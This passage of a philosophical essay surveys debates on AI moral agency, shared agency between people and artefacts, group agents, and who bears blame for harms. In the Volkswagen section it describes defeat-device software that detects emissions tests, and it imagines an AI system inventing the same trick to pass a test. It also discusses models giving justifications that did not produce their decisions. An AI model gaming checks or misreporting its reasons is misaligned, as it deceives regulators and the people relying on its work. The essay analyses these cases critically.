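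Brophy illustrates them with an imaginary driverless bus controlled by a language model. In one scenario, a passenger in a wheelchair needs extra time to board. In another, the brakes fail, and the bus must hit either five students or a woman with a baby. He put five such scenarios to ChatGPT-4o, along with a version of Kant's case of the murderer who asks where his victim is, and found the answers impressive. This was a demonstration, without scores or a comparison group, and Brophy says researchers still need to develop good measures. The model also only had to describe what a bus should do, which is much easier than running one.

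He considers the objection that simulated ethics is "moral fakery", like an actor playing a virtuous person. He accepts the comparison, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. But the difference between an actor and a virtuous person matters most in situations nobody rehearsed, and those are the hardest to test. He also allows a model to justify a decision with sound reasons that did not produce it, which he calls "sound confabulation". That may help people review the decision, but it gives them little basis for predicting the next one.

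In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 to examine how researchers have been testing models. They did not test any models themselves. All but one of the papers assessed the models' verdicts, and 52 compared these verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgements of crowd workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether a model's justifications were the real grounds for its verdicts.

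Almost all the papers also gave models cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. The landlord's agent has to notice for itself that a long email about a boiler mentions a newborn baby, and by their count only one paper tested anything like this. All but eight papers asked models to solve problems that a human would face, so the tests also build in the human standard.

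Snoswell and colleagues propose looking for a reasonable agent instead of a correct one. Such an agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. People still have to decide which verdicts are acceptable, but none of the four conditions requires a human mind. The proposal is therefore a promising test for a different kind of moral agent, although Snoswell and colleagues make no claims about models' moral status.

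Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, revises Moor's scheme for regulators. He argues that it takes too little account of a system's relations with the people and institutions around it, and adds an index based on complexity, autonomy and predictability. He developed the index through conceptual analysis and examples, so there is no evidence yet on whether it improves regulation. The index would have drawn attention to Amazon's program, which was complex and hard to predict but had no moral sensitivity. It can therefore help regulators decide what to supervise, but none of its three factors shows that a system can respond to a moral reason. Czyszczoń also classes most current AI as implicit agents because, he says, their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety limits. This description fits a content filter better than the landlord's agent, which had no rule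 about babies and boilers.

### The case against building them

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to build machines that reason morally. They distinguish being in a moral situation from having a moral role. The program Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but the human operator makes the decision. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home should be safe around the residents, but no one expects it to reason about ethics.

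Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should build safe machines and call them safe. Lawn mowers, for example, have guards over their blades. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where it operates, just as they don't use chainsaws in nurseries. They also doubt that a machine could reliably tell what is right. If an elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, fetching it may harm his health, but refusing limits his freedom. Even if machines did reason better than people, people who left moral decisions to them might lose their own moral skills. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore call for a moratorium on selling robots that are supposed to have ethical reasoning skills.

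Poulsen and colleagues reply separately and agree on little except that the research is worthwhile. Winfield, one of the co-authors, is sceptical about using moral machines outside the laboratory. Susan and Michael Anderson consider the need for machine ethics inevitable, because developers are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. They would keep people in charge where the ethics is disputed, and they would blame a machine's designers and builders for its conduct. This answers the worry that moral machines would take over human responsibility, at least if the law follows their advice.

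Fabio Fossa's reply concerns the distinction between situations and roles. He argues that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, handing the whole task to an autonomous machine also hands over the moral role. Corti avoids this only because an operator still decides, and that safeguard may weaken over time. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* warns that doctors may hesitate to overrule a machine's advice if a lawyer could later find the record, so that the machine gradually moves from advising to deciding.

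Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that many machines need only safety features, and that the word "moral" can make a product sound more caring than it is. Their alternative works less well for the landlord's agent. He could require it to ask him before booking anything, but if he lets it set the order of repairs, it has to compare the tenants' needs somehow. First come, first served would have left the baby without heating for longer.

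## Agency shared between people and the artefacts they use

Several people and systems were involved when the landlord's AI agent sent the plumber to the flat with the newborn baby. The landlord had put the agent in charge of repairs, engineers had trained its model, and it booked the visit through the plumber's own system. Philosophers such as Johnson and Floridi ask whether a machine like this is a moral agent by itself. Others think the question should be about the people and artefacts as a group, because they act together. If they are right, the claim that moral agency belongs to a single agent is false, whatever machines can or can't do alone.

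### Latour's door-closer

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour argues that sociologists overlook the many artefacts that regulate people's behaviour. He was a leading proponent of actor-network theory, which attributes events to networks of people and things.

Latour's main example is the door of a research centre in Paris. In winter the building stays warm only if visitors close the door behind them, and they often forget. The centre could hire a porter, but a porter costs money and may leave the door unattended. A strong spring is more reliable, but it slams the door on anyone who doesn't hurry through. Latour prefers a spring with a hydraulic piston, which stores some of the energy that people use to open the door and then closes it slowly.

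In his terms, the centre has *delegated* a job to the door-closer, and the door-closer *prescribes* behaviour to people in return. People have to be quick to get through the door with the plain spring and strong to open it with the piston, so his young nephews and his grandmother couldn't get past the piston without help. He suggests finding out what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it.

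Latour calls anything that acts an *actant*, whether or not it is human. His principle of symmetry is that we should study all actants in the same way, without deciding beforehand which abilities belong to people and which to things. In his view, describing a hinge as having only inert force is as much a choice as describing it as having a personality.

He also thinks engineers can build morality into things. With one kind of Berlin door key, a tenant who has unlocked the front door can get the key back only by pushing it through the lock and locking the door from the other side. This usually keeps the building secure, but we can't judge the tenant by it, because she locks the door to get her key back. If the owner fitted an ordinary lock, we would find out whether she cared about her neighbours' safety. The key is not conscientious just because it does a job that conscientious tenants would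 otherwise do.

### Whether guns or people kill

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), Latour argues that when a person uses a gun, the one who acts is somebody new, a "citizen-gun". The person changes, since a man who only wanted to injure someone may want to kill once he has a gun in his hand. The gun changes too, since a sporting gun becomes a weapon when he points it at someone. Latour rejects both the claim by supporters of gun control that guns kill people and the National Rifle Association's reply that people kill people. The first suggests that a gun turns a good citizen into a killer, and the second that it only speeds up what a bad person would have done anyway.

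Latour concludes that action belongs to whole associations of people and things. "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," he writes. He holds that the people and things involved in a shooting, which he calls actants, must share responsibility for it.

If "responsibility" means causal responsibility, the gun plainly has some. But it is not a fitting target of blame, and nothing in the example suggests otherwise. The gun's causal role may not reduce the man's blame either. If holding a gun predictably makes angry people more dangerous, someone who picks one up in a rage takes a serious risk, and so does whoever sold it to him without asking questions. On Latour's description, people can therefore be responsible for more.

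Latour's concept of "blackboxing", the process that hides the many parts and people behind a working artefact, also helps to explain why nobody noticed the bias in Amazon's recruitment program at first. He observes that lecturers treat an overhead projector as a single thing until it breaks down. Then repairers gather round it and reveal its many parts, each with its own function. Amazon's recruiters saw a score of one to five stars for each candidate. Once the company found that the program penalised women, the scores turned out to depend on hundreds of models, a decade of CVs, and the people who had selected both.

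On this account, if a recruiter passed over the captain of the women's chess club because a ranking gave her two stars, the agent was the recruiter and the ranking combined. A recruiter with a ranking may behave quite differently from one with unmarked CVs. The account helps an investigator work out where to look, but not who deserves blame.

### Verbeek's mediation theory

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek also thinks people and artefacts produce moral actions together, but, as Brey notes, he rejects Latour's symmetry between them. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) reports that he criticises traditional ethics for treating artefacts as passive instruments whose moral relevance depends entirely on people. He calls them mediators instead, because they help shape what people perceive and do.

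The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on computing and responsibility describes an example of this. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 passengers, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking military aircraft. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the article says their captains did not dispute the identification because they thought the sophisticated Aegis defence system on the *Vincennes* gave its crew information they lacked. Aegis affected what the captains thought they knew, and so what seemed reasonable to do, without forcing them to stay silent.

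An artefact can also create moral decisions. Verbeek has used the example of an ultrasound scan, which may show that a fetus could have a serious condition. The parents then have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Once scans are available, declining one is a decision too. In *Morality in Design*, Verbeek argues that technologies contribute so much to people's actions that it is plausible to ascribe some morality to them.

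In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) borrows the idea of a "script", the way an artefact shapes its users' behaviour. He treats moral agency as a composite: the user acts, the designer shapes what the user is likely to do, and the artefact mediates between them, sometimes in ways that neither foresaw. He argues that we should judge a technology by its script as well as by its purpose and how well it works, and that designers have a specific responsibility because they write the script.

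Amazon's engineers therefore had to think about more than the accuracy of the scores. A recruiter who opens a ranked list sees that a candidate has two stars before she reads that the candidate was a chess captain. The engineers could have shown her what had lowered the score, or left out the stars and only grouped similar CVs. Their choice of a single rating was part of the script, and they are responsible for it even if every rating was fair.

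The penalty for the word "women's" is harder to attribute. The engineers did not write it into the script, and the recruiters did not bring it to their use of the tool, so on Verbeek's account it looks like the artefact's own contribution. That account describes what happened reasonably well, but it doesn't address whether the engineers should have checked for the penalty.

### The Volkswagen fraud

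Deborah Johnson, who denied that computers can form intentions, later developed another composite account with Mario Verdicchio. They distinguish causal agency, which anything with effects can have, from intentional agency, which requires intentions. They add *triadic agency*, which a user, a designer and an artefact have together when people use the artefact to achieve a goal.

Their main example is Volkswagen. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that the company's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that used sensors to detect an emissions test. The software turned on emissions-reducing equipment during tests and turned it off in ordinary driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

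Johnson and Verdicchio define the "user" as whoever commissions an artefact, so in the Volkswagen case the users are the company's top managers rather than the motorists. The managers wanted a car that performed well and passed the emissions test, the engineers wrote software to achieve this, and the software switched the car between test and road settings. All three were essential to the fraud, but only the managers and engineers can be responsible, because only they had intentions.

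The managers said that the engineers had acted on their own because they were afraid to report that the engines would fail. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that the managers had set the goals and created a culture in which engineers feared the consequences of failure. Even if the managers never intended to break the law, their intentions helped bring about the fraud.

Johnson and Verdicchio next imagine that Volkswagen replaces the engineers with an AI system and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The system invents the same trick. They presented this case as futuristic, but AI systems now routinely write software to meet a stated goal. Johnson and Verdicchio say that the system would be part of the triad but could be neither malicious nor negligent, because it has no intentions. To find out who was responsible, they would ask what the managers were thinking when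 they gave it the goal, and whether the people who built it had tried to make it obey the law. If another machine had built it, they would keep going back until they reached human beings.

This is the human-traceability claim, and they give two reasons for it. The first is that computation and intentions are different kinds of thing, though they admit they have no decisive evidence against the view that something computational could be a mental state. The second is that holding people responsible motivates them to behave well, so responsibility should go to those who can prevent harm. That is a good reason to hold Volkswagen's managers accountable for what their AI system does. It is a weaker reason to hold them responsible in the sense of blaming them, since someone can be well placed to prevent the next accident without having been at fault for the last one.

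In Amazon's triad, the executives who commissioned the tool were the users, the Edinburgh team were the designers, and the program was the artefact. The recruiters are harder to place because they used the program without commissioning it. Nobody seems to have intended to mark women down, so the charge against the executives and engineers would be negligence. The program's part in the triad does not reduce anyone's blame.

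### Machines under supervision

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that self-driving cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated forms of agency, but denies that they act independently of people. People start them, supervise them and can update their software, so he sees what the machines do as part of a collaboration in which people are in charge. He therefore thinks that there is less reason to worry about responsibility gaps than some ethicists suppose, and that the main question is which of the people involved is most responsible.

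One objection to Nyholm's view is that the passenger and the self-driving car aren't really collaborating. Two people carrying a piano downstairs know that they are doing it together, and each adjusts to help the other. The car responds to its passenger, but it presumably doesn't understand that they have a joint project. We could then say that the passenger is using the car as a tool, and apply the ordinary rules about responsibility for using tools. Much of Nyholm's conclusion would still hold, because the responsible party would still be human, but the machine's agency would play no part in explaining why.

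The other difficulty is that the people who build and use a machine may not be collaborating. Amazon's recruiters could ignore a ranking but presumably could not retrain the models, and the engineers who could retrain them may not have known how recruiters used the results. Each group supervised part of the process, and the chess captain could lose her interview because each relied on the other to catch mistakes. If responsibility depends on who could control and update the program, the engineers and their managers are most responsible. The recruiters are still responsible for how much they trusted the star ratings.

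### Brey's moral factors

Brey wants to keep the networks but stop calling artefacts moral agents. He agrees with Latour that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same speed limit. But we can argue with the officer, whereas we can only redesign or remove the speed bump. He thinks calling both of them agents hides this difference. It also hides the fact that a speed bump slows cars because designers and traffic controllers intend it to.

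He proposes the term *moral factor* for anything in a network that helps to determine a moral outcome or how someone behaves morally. A factor is positive or negative relative to some moral principle and can be intentional or accidental. For safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that slows traffic is an accidental positive one. Oil poured on the road to cause a crash is an intentional negative factor.

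Brey calls the study of such networks *structural ethics*. Its aims are to explain how a network produces its results, evaluate whether the arrangement is good, and recommend changes. For example, someone checking whether a CCTV system protects privacy would look at the software, the operators and their rules, and who can enter the room with the screens. Brey intends it to supplement the ethics of individual people, who deliberate and bear all the responsibility.

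In Brey's terms, Amazon's program was an accidental negative factor in the fair treatment of applicants. So were the old CVs, while any recruiter who looked beyond the top of the ranking was a positive factor. This description is clear and doesn't suggest that the program had something against women. But "accidental" covers both failing to notice a harm and letting a known harm continue, which is much worse. By 2015 people at Amazon knew that the program penalised women, and if recruiters had kept using an uncorrected version, the harm would still have been unintended. An investigator would also have to establish what each person knew and when.

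### Whether responsibility dissolves in the network

Fritz, Brandt and Gimpel want to reserve the term "moral agent" for human beings, and they object to composite accounts for including a computer's behaviour in moral agency. They criticise Johnson on this ground. They go further in criticising Verbeek, arguing that if agency emerges from a network, responsibility dissolves and the explanation becomes circular.

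Shared agency might leave no one at Amazon responsible. The recruiter could say that the ranking influenced her, the engineer could say that a recruiter made the choice, and the executive could say that he never saw the list. If the network as a whole passed over the chess captain, all of them are partly right, but a network can't apologise or change its behaviour.

Verbeek can reply that people who act together may still be at fault separately. If two people drop a piano because one of them was looking at his phone, we can blame him even though both were carrying it. Similarly, we can hold a designer responsible for the script and a user responsible for how she follows it. This reply works only if each person had some control, since we would not blame the man with the phone if he couldn't have put it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that artefacts shape human action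 without determining it, and that people often use them in ways their designers did not foresee.

Latour cannot give this reply as easily. He says he cannot start from fully formed human subjects, though he may end up with them. If so, he can't begin by assuming that the recruiter had the capacities that make blame appropriate. He could answer that he is only describing how actions come about, but then someone who wants to know whom to blame needs another theory.

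The charge of circularity is that we explain what the recruiter did by the network's agency, and then explain the network's agency by what its members did. This would be a serious problem for anyone who thought people had no agency outside networks. But the recruiter had habits and beliefs before she opened the list, and the program already had its weights. We can describe each separately and then say what changed when she used the program. Latour's own story about the gun works this way, beginning with an angry man who has not yet picked it up.

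The claim that people and artefacts influence each other is not circular. Amazon's earlier applicants determined what its program learned, and the program's rankings could then have influenced whom the company hired next. These steps occur at different times, and an investigator could check each one.

### Whether "agent" adds anything

Johnson and Verdicchio include the defeat device in the agency behind the fraud, rather than calling it a cause, even though they hold only people responsible. They argue that artefacts get too little attention and that this one shaped the engineers' intentions as well as carrying out a plan. The engineers could plan to cheat in this way only if software could recognise a test.

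That point is useful, but we can make it without the word "agent". According to Brey, Johnson and Thomas Powers had earlier argued that there are practical reasons to call artefacts agents, since doing so draws attention to the moral consequences of design. Brey agrees that we should judge such concepts by their usefulness, but he thinks this one does more harm than good because it makes us lose sight of deliberation and responsibility. He seems to be right about the defeat device and Amazon's program, since the term "moral factor" lets us describe everything they did without implying that they are guilty.

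The landlord's AI agent is a harder case. Brey separated people from artefacts mainly because we can argue with people, and nobody could have argued with Amazon's program about the chess captain. But if the landlord tells his AI agent that the other tenant is eighty and has no hot water, it may compare the two flats again and change the order of the repairs. The term "moral factor" does not cover this, so Brey would need his separate category of quasi-moral agents to describe it.

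## Organisations as moral agents, and whether AI systems resemble them

A company can apparently apologise for what it did, unlike a loose network of people and artefacts. Its chief executive can speak for it, its board can change its rules, and a court can fine it. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can also be to blame.

Individualists think that only individual people can be moral agents, so any blame for what a company does belongs to particular managers, employees or owners. Defenders of group agents think that some organised groups are moral agents in addition to their members. If they are right, the single-agent claim is false. The human-only claim is also false on its stricter reading, because a company consists of human beings but is not itself a human being.

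In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) illustrates the dispute with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had very bad safety standards, and a commentator described it as "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet nobody was held legally responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm, because the law focused on individual liability and did not account for the organisation's sloppiness.

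Individualists have to accept this outcome if the individuals involved deserve so little blame in total. List thinks the company itself was a candidate for blame, but he admits that we can't infer this just from disliking the alternative. A freak stampede in a town centre may injure people even though nobody did wrong, and we don't conclude that the crowd is to blame. To blame a ferry company, we need a reason to think it is a different kind of thing from a crowd.

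### Whether companies have intentions

In an influential argument, the philosopher Peter French claimed in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) that a company is a moral agent because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of an organisational chart, which sets out who holds which role, and policies for making decisions. Suppose two members of a lender's credit committee vote for a loan, one to please her boss and the other to get home early. Neither cares about the lender's plan to expand in the north. But if the committee followed its procedures and the loan fits the plan, French can say that the lender made the loan in order to expand.

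Critics reply that companies often don't make decisions the way their organisational charts describe. If one domineering executive actually made the decision, it is more natural to blame him than the company. French's account works best for organisations whose staff follow the procedures, though an informal habit of deferring to that executive could also count as part of how the company decides.

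List and Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) together, start from a general definition of an agent. An intentional agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue its goals. Sceptics such as Anthony Quinton think that groups have beliefs and goals only metaphorically. For Quinton, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that most industrial workers are. List thinks this may be right about the working class, which is not organised enough to be an agent, but he offers an argument that some groups really are agents:

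1. Social scientists can't explain what certain organised groups do without treating them as intentional agents.
2. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to think that these groups are intentional agents.

List's examples for the first premise are economists' models of firms that maximise profit and models of the Cold War as a game between two rational players. These models are useful, but it may also be possible to explain the same events by what the managers and politicians wanted. The conclusion is also modest, since List allows that even a thermostat can meet his definition of an intentional agent, and a group needs much more than this to be a moral agent.

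### Three loan officers and an inconsistent majority

A stronger reason for treating groups as agents is that a group sometimes has to reach a judgement most of its members reject, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three loan officers are considering an application from a woman who would put up her house as security. Under the lender's rules, they must approve the loan if she can afford the repayments and understands the terms, and refuse it otherwise.

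| | Can she afford the repayments? | Does she understand the terms? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each officer's are consistent. Most of them think she can afford the loan, most think she understands it, and most want to refuse it. If they vote only on whether to approve the loan, they will turn her down without a reason that most of them accept. If they vote on the first two questions and derive the third answer from those votes, which List calls the premise-based procedure, they will approve a loan that two of the three oppose.

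List's own example is a court with three judges and three premises, in which the procedure leads the court to find a defendant liable although every judge thinks he isn't. More generally, List reports that no democratically organised group can always follow the majority on several logically connected questions and be sure of staying consistent, so to keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes depart from what most of its members think.

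Suppose the lender follows the premise-based procedure, the woman can't keep up the repayments, and she loses her house. List argues that we can't always assign the group's responsibility to the members who voted for the outcome, because there may be too few of them or, as in the court, none. An individualist can answer that we should look instead at who accepted the premises. Officers A and B both said that she could afford the loan, so if they read her bank statements carelessly, they are to blame, even though B wanted to refuse it. Whoever chose the procedure may share the blame. The dilemma therefore shows that a group's judgement need not match its members' views on the same question, but we need a further argument to show that any blame is left over once these individuals have been assigned theirs.

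Some critics of List and Pettit also point out that members can vote strategically. Officer C thinks the woman understands the terms, but if he votes "no" on that question anyway, he changes the majority and the lender refuses the loan. To predict the committee's decision, we have to know what C wants and how far he will go to get it. This makes it less plausible that we must treat the committee as an agent to explain its behaviour.

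### When a group is fit to be held responsible

Pettit, and later List and Pettit together, set three conditions for holding an agent responsible:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence to judge its options morally.
3. It has the control needed to choose between them.

None of these conditions mentions being human. In his later work, List adds that the agent must be able to act on its moral judgements.

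The lender faces a morally significant choice, since someone could lose her home. It can judge that choice if it has, for example, a policy against loans that borrowers can't repay and staff who check for such loans. List thinks control is the hardest condition to establish. He requires that the group could have acted differently, and that its own decision, rather than an accident lower in the organisation, made the difference to what happened. The lender could have refused the loan, and it paid out the money because its committee decided to. If a clerk had typed the wrong account number, the lender would have paid someone without deciding to.

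List compares the members of a group to the parts of a body. A person's visual cortex helps her to act, but she is the one who acts. The comparison is less helpful with blame, because a loan officer, unlike a visual cortex, can be careless. List accepts this, and thinks individuals may share responsibility if they knowingly and willingly carried out a decision, authorised it or designed the organisation. He denies only that their shares must add up to the total responsibility.

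He would let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they could show that they are fit to be held responsible. Under this rule, if the ferry company wasn't fit, it should never have been allowed to run a ferry. An individualist also has reason to want someone at a ferry company to check the doors, so the rule is sensible whatever one thinks of corporate moral agency.

List thinks that only something with at least the potential for consciousness can matter morally for its own sake, and that companies lack that potential. He thinks they may still have rights, such as the right to own property, but only because this serves people and perhaps animals. If he is right, moral agents that are not moral patients already exist, and Floridi and Sanders were wrong to call the idea unrealistic.

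### List's case for responsible machines

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) extends this account to AI. List describes a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. AI systems, like companies, can have goals and representations and act on them, so he sees no reason in principle why they could not also meet the conditions for responsibility. They would have to be what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that they could respond with reasons when we challenged what they did. List did not claim that any system at the time met this standard.

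One objection is that people design, own and run every AI system, so any responsibility must be theirs. In reply, List argues that parents help to make their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He adds that a company can act only if some of its members act, whereas an AI system may run with little or no human input. He thinks machines could therefore be more autonomous than companies in this respect.

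He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance and war, only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. Insurance or other assets would back this up, so that victims could get compensation. Where it isn't realistic to build a moral agent, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. He wants to stop people from escaping the consequences of a risky decision by saying "the algorithm did it".

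List describes two ways to build moral agency into a machine. Engineers can program moral rules into it, which makes it easier to check in advance, but the rules are very hard to write down. They can instead train it on many examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgement but makes it harder to verify. Developers of language models now rely heavily on training, so a regulator who applied List's first condition would have to judge a model mostly by testing how it behaves.

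### Da Silva's objections

Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that both of List's conditions are mistaken. Requiring moral agency is too strict. If a program diagnosed an illness more accurately than doctors do but couldn't make moral judgements, banning it would lead to avoidable deaths. Regulators could instead monitor its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous. Da Silva supported this partly by saying that machines able to reason at all were still largely theoretical, which is no longer true. But the example still holds, because an accurate diagnostic program would be worth having even without a moral sense.

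List would allow such a program if someone accepted liability for it. Da Silva thinks this is unfair. List wants someone to accept liability because nobody may be fully responsible for the harm, so the rule would hold a person fully liable who, by hypothesis, is not fully to blame. Existing strict liability covers smaller harms, such as those from contaminated food, whereas a mistaken military strike could be far worse.

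This objection is weaker if we keep liability separate from responsibility. Under strict liability, a manufacturer has to pay whether or not it did wrong, and it may be fair to ask this of someone who profits from the risk. But the same distinction limits what List's proposal can achieve. If the problem was that nobody was to blame, making the manufacturer liable doesn't solve it, though it gives the victim someone to claim from.

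Da Silva also doubts that the analogy with companies can tell us who should pay. Directors belong to their company and agreed to take on legal duties, but nobody has that relationship to a program that keeps changing after a hospital has bought it. The developer may no longer be following the program, and the hospital may not notice every change. List could make a licence conditional on someone volunteering to take on the legal duties, but Da Silva expects that only a company would plausibly volunteer. We would then be applying the rules for companies, and the machine's own agency would make no difference to who pays.

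This is his best point, and it also applies to List's suggestion that a machine might have assets to pay compensation. Unless the law lets machines own property, those assets will belong to the developer, so a claim against the machine will in practice be a claim against the developer.

For medicine, Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without making anyone liable. But if developers funded it through premiums that rose with the harm their products did, it would work much like strict liability. If taxpayers funded it, developers would have less reason to make their products safe.

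### What human members add

A company also differs from a machine because it contains people who can feel guilty about what it has done. After a disaster, a manager may be ashamed, tell the truth to an inquiry and press for better safety rules. The philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks blame requires something like this capacity for guilt. On her view, a responsible agent must be able to experience the thought that it will do wrong. A group can do this through its human members, but a machine can't.

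Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, rejects the requirement that a moral agent be able to feel, because people boycott companies that pollute rivers while knowing that a company feels nothing. But those people may expect the boycott to worry or embarrass somebody at the company. The argument would be stronger if people still saw a point in blaming a company whose employees couldn't feel anything either.

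Courtenage nevertheless thinks, for a different reason, that companies can be responsible and current machines can't. He treats a machine's design as a kind of covert manipulation, much as Hakli and Mäkelä do. Companies have designs too, such as their founding documents, but their members have wills that those documents did not create. For example, a board may rewrite the company's goals because its members have come to care about the environment. Courtenage concludes that a company is only partly manipulated, and that only total manipulation excuses an agent from responsibility. A machine's users may also want to change it, but they are not parts of it, so the machine isn't free just because they are.

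This explains why a company with a lively board seems more responsible than a machine, but it raises a problem for the idea of a group agent. If the company is free only because its members are, an individualist will ask why we shouldn't blame only the members. List can reply that members' free choices may combine into a decision that few or none of them favoured, as in the case of the loan officers. But then perhaps nobody freely chose that decision, and it is unclear how the members' freedom made it free. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid the problem by denying that either robots or collectives are morally responsible.

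Courtenage also allows that a machine might have the freedom that responsibility requires if its design is weak enough. He imagines a robot with the general goal of making people happy, which has to learn for itself how to do so. This exception could be large, because he doesn't say how weak a design must be, and a language model trained to be helpful and left to work out what this means in each situation looks closer to his robot than to a program with one fixed task.

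### Groups with human and AI members

A company in which AI systems held some of the posts would be neither a purely human group nor a machine. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), a workshop in Oxford, covered both this possibility and the analogy between AI and groups. In French's terms, an AI system would count as a member, and not just a tool, if the company's policies gave it a post and treated its decisions as the company's own. For example, a program whose vote on a loan counts as much as an officer's has such a post, while a spreadsheet that calculates repayments does not.

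Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that such groups may often escape blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is to blame for an action only if it could have brought a grasp of moral matters to bear on that action.
2. A group gets its grasp of moral matters from its members.
3. Current and near-future AI systems have no such grasp.
4. So a mixed group is to blame for an action only if its human members played a suitable part in bringing the action about.

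Suppose the lender replaces officers B and C with AI systems and keeps A. If A reads every file and can stop any loan, the lender can still apply a human's moral understanding to each one. If the AI systems approve the loans and A sees only the monthly totals, the lender can't do this, and on this view it isn't to blame for the particular loan that made the woman lose her house.

The lender may still be to blame for setting things up this way. People decided that A would see only totals, and they could have asked what would happen to borrowers who couldn't repay. This makes it harder for a company to escape blame by automating its decisions. But if the managers tested the arrangement carefully and had no reason to expect bad loans, the company's earlier decision may have been blameless as well.

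Someone could also avoid the problem by blaming the human members as a smaller group. Storrs-Fox replies that they may not form a group agent. A company's left-handed employees are not a group agent, because they have no goals or decisions apart from the company's, and they wouldn't become one if machines took over all the right-handed employees' jobs. This seems right if the remaining people are scattered across departments, but less convincing if they are the board, which has its own procedures and can make decisions together.

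Storrs-Fox wants companies and regulators to put people in the right places, and thinks that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of mixed groups. The third premise is the least secure part of his argument. If Semler is right that moral understanding doesn't require feeling, a future AI member might itself supply that understanding. But her view that current systems have only minimal moral competence would give his argument much of the support it needs for now.

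### Hundreds of copies of one model

A team could also consist entirely of AI systems running on the same model. For example, the lender could now replace A as well and give its applications to 900 copies of one model.

In some ways the 900 copies would be less of a group than the three human officers were. If each officer misjudges one file in ten and their mistakes are independent, a majority of the three will misjudge just under three files in a hundred. If the 900 copies all read the same file and make the same mistakes, their majority will be wrong as often as one copy, which is one time in ten. In practice the copies would differ a little, because they produce text partly at random, but 900 votes for a loan would still be much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

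The copies could disagree more if they saw different things. One might read the woman's payslips, another her bank statements and a third her letters, and together they could produce the pattern of votes in the table. The team would then need a procedure for reaching a consistent decision, and might approve a loan that most of the copies would refuse. A team can therefore reach judgements that differ from those of its members even when the members are identical.

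Pettit (2023) offers a fuller test by distinguishing five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing a purpose, the acquiescence of members, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The lender's team could plausibly have the first four. It can change its approach when a plan fails, the copies follow the common plan, and the lender can appoint one copy to reconcile the others' reports and speak for the team.

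Keeping commitments is harder for the team. If the woman complains, the copy that speaks for the team may promise to treat the next borrower more carefully. But the lender may shut down all 900 copies that evening, and the copies it starts in the morning may have no record of the promise. A company can keep its promises after everyone who made them has left, because it has records, property and successors whose job is to honour them. If the lender gave its team a permanent record that later copies had to follow, the team would be more like a company whose staff change, but it would still have nothing of its own with which to compensate the woman.

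Even a team that passed this test might not be to blame. List could count it as responsible if it judged its choices morally, acted on those judgements and had enough information and control. For Courtenage, no member of a team of machines with tightly specified goals has a will free of its design, so adding copies wouldn't help. Storrs-Fox's argument also excludes the team if none of the copies can grasp moral matters.

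These accounts differ less about the lender. Its 900 copies do the work of a department, and a company usually can't escape blame by saying that one of its departments made the decision. But a department normally has a manager who understands what is at stake for the borrowers. If nobody at the lender can follow what the copies are doing, we can call them a department and know which company the woman should complain to, but we still won't know whether anyone there could have prevented what happened to her.

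## Harms that many separate actions produce together

The woman who lost her house knows to complain to the lender, however it organises its 900 copies. Other harms have no group agent to blame, because they come from people, firms and programs that have no common plan. The people and firms may not know about one another.

Such harms can arise in two ways. In a problem of many hands, several people are partly at fault, but it is hard to work out who is responsible for what. In what Floridi calls a distributed moral action, individually harmless contributions combine to cause harm.

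### The Therac-25

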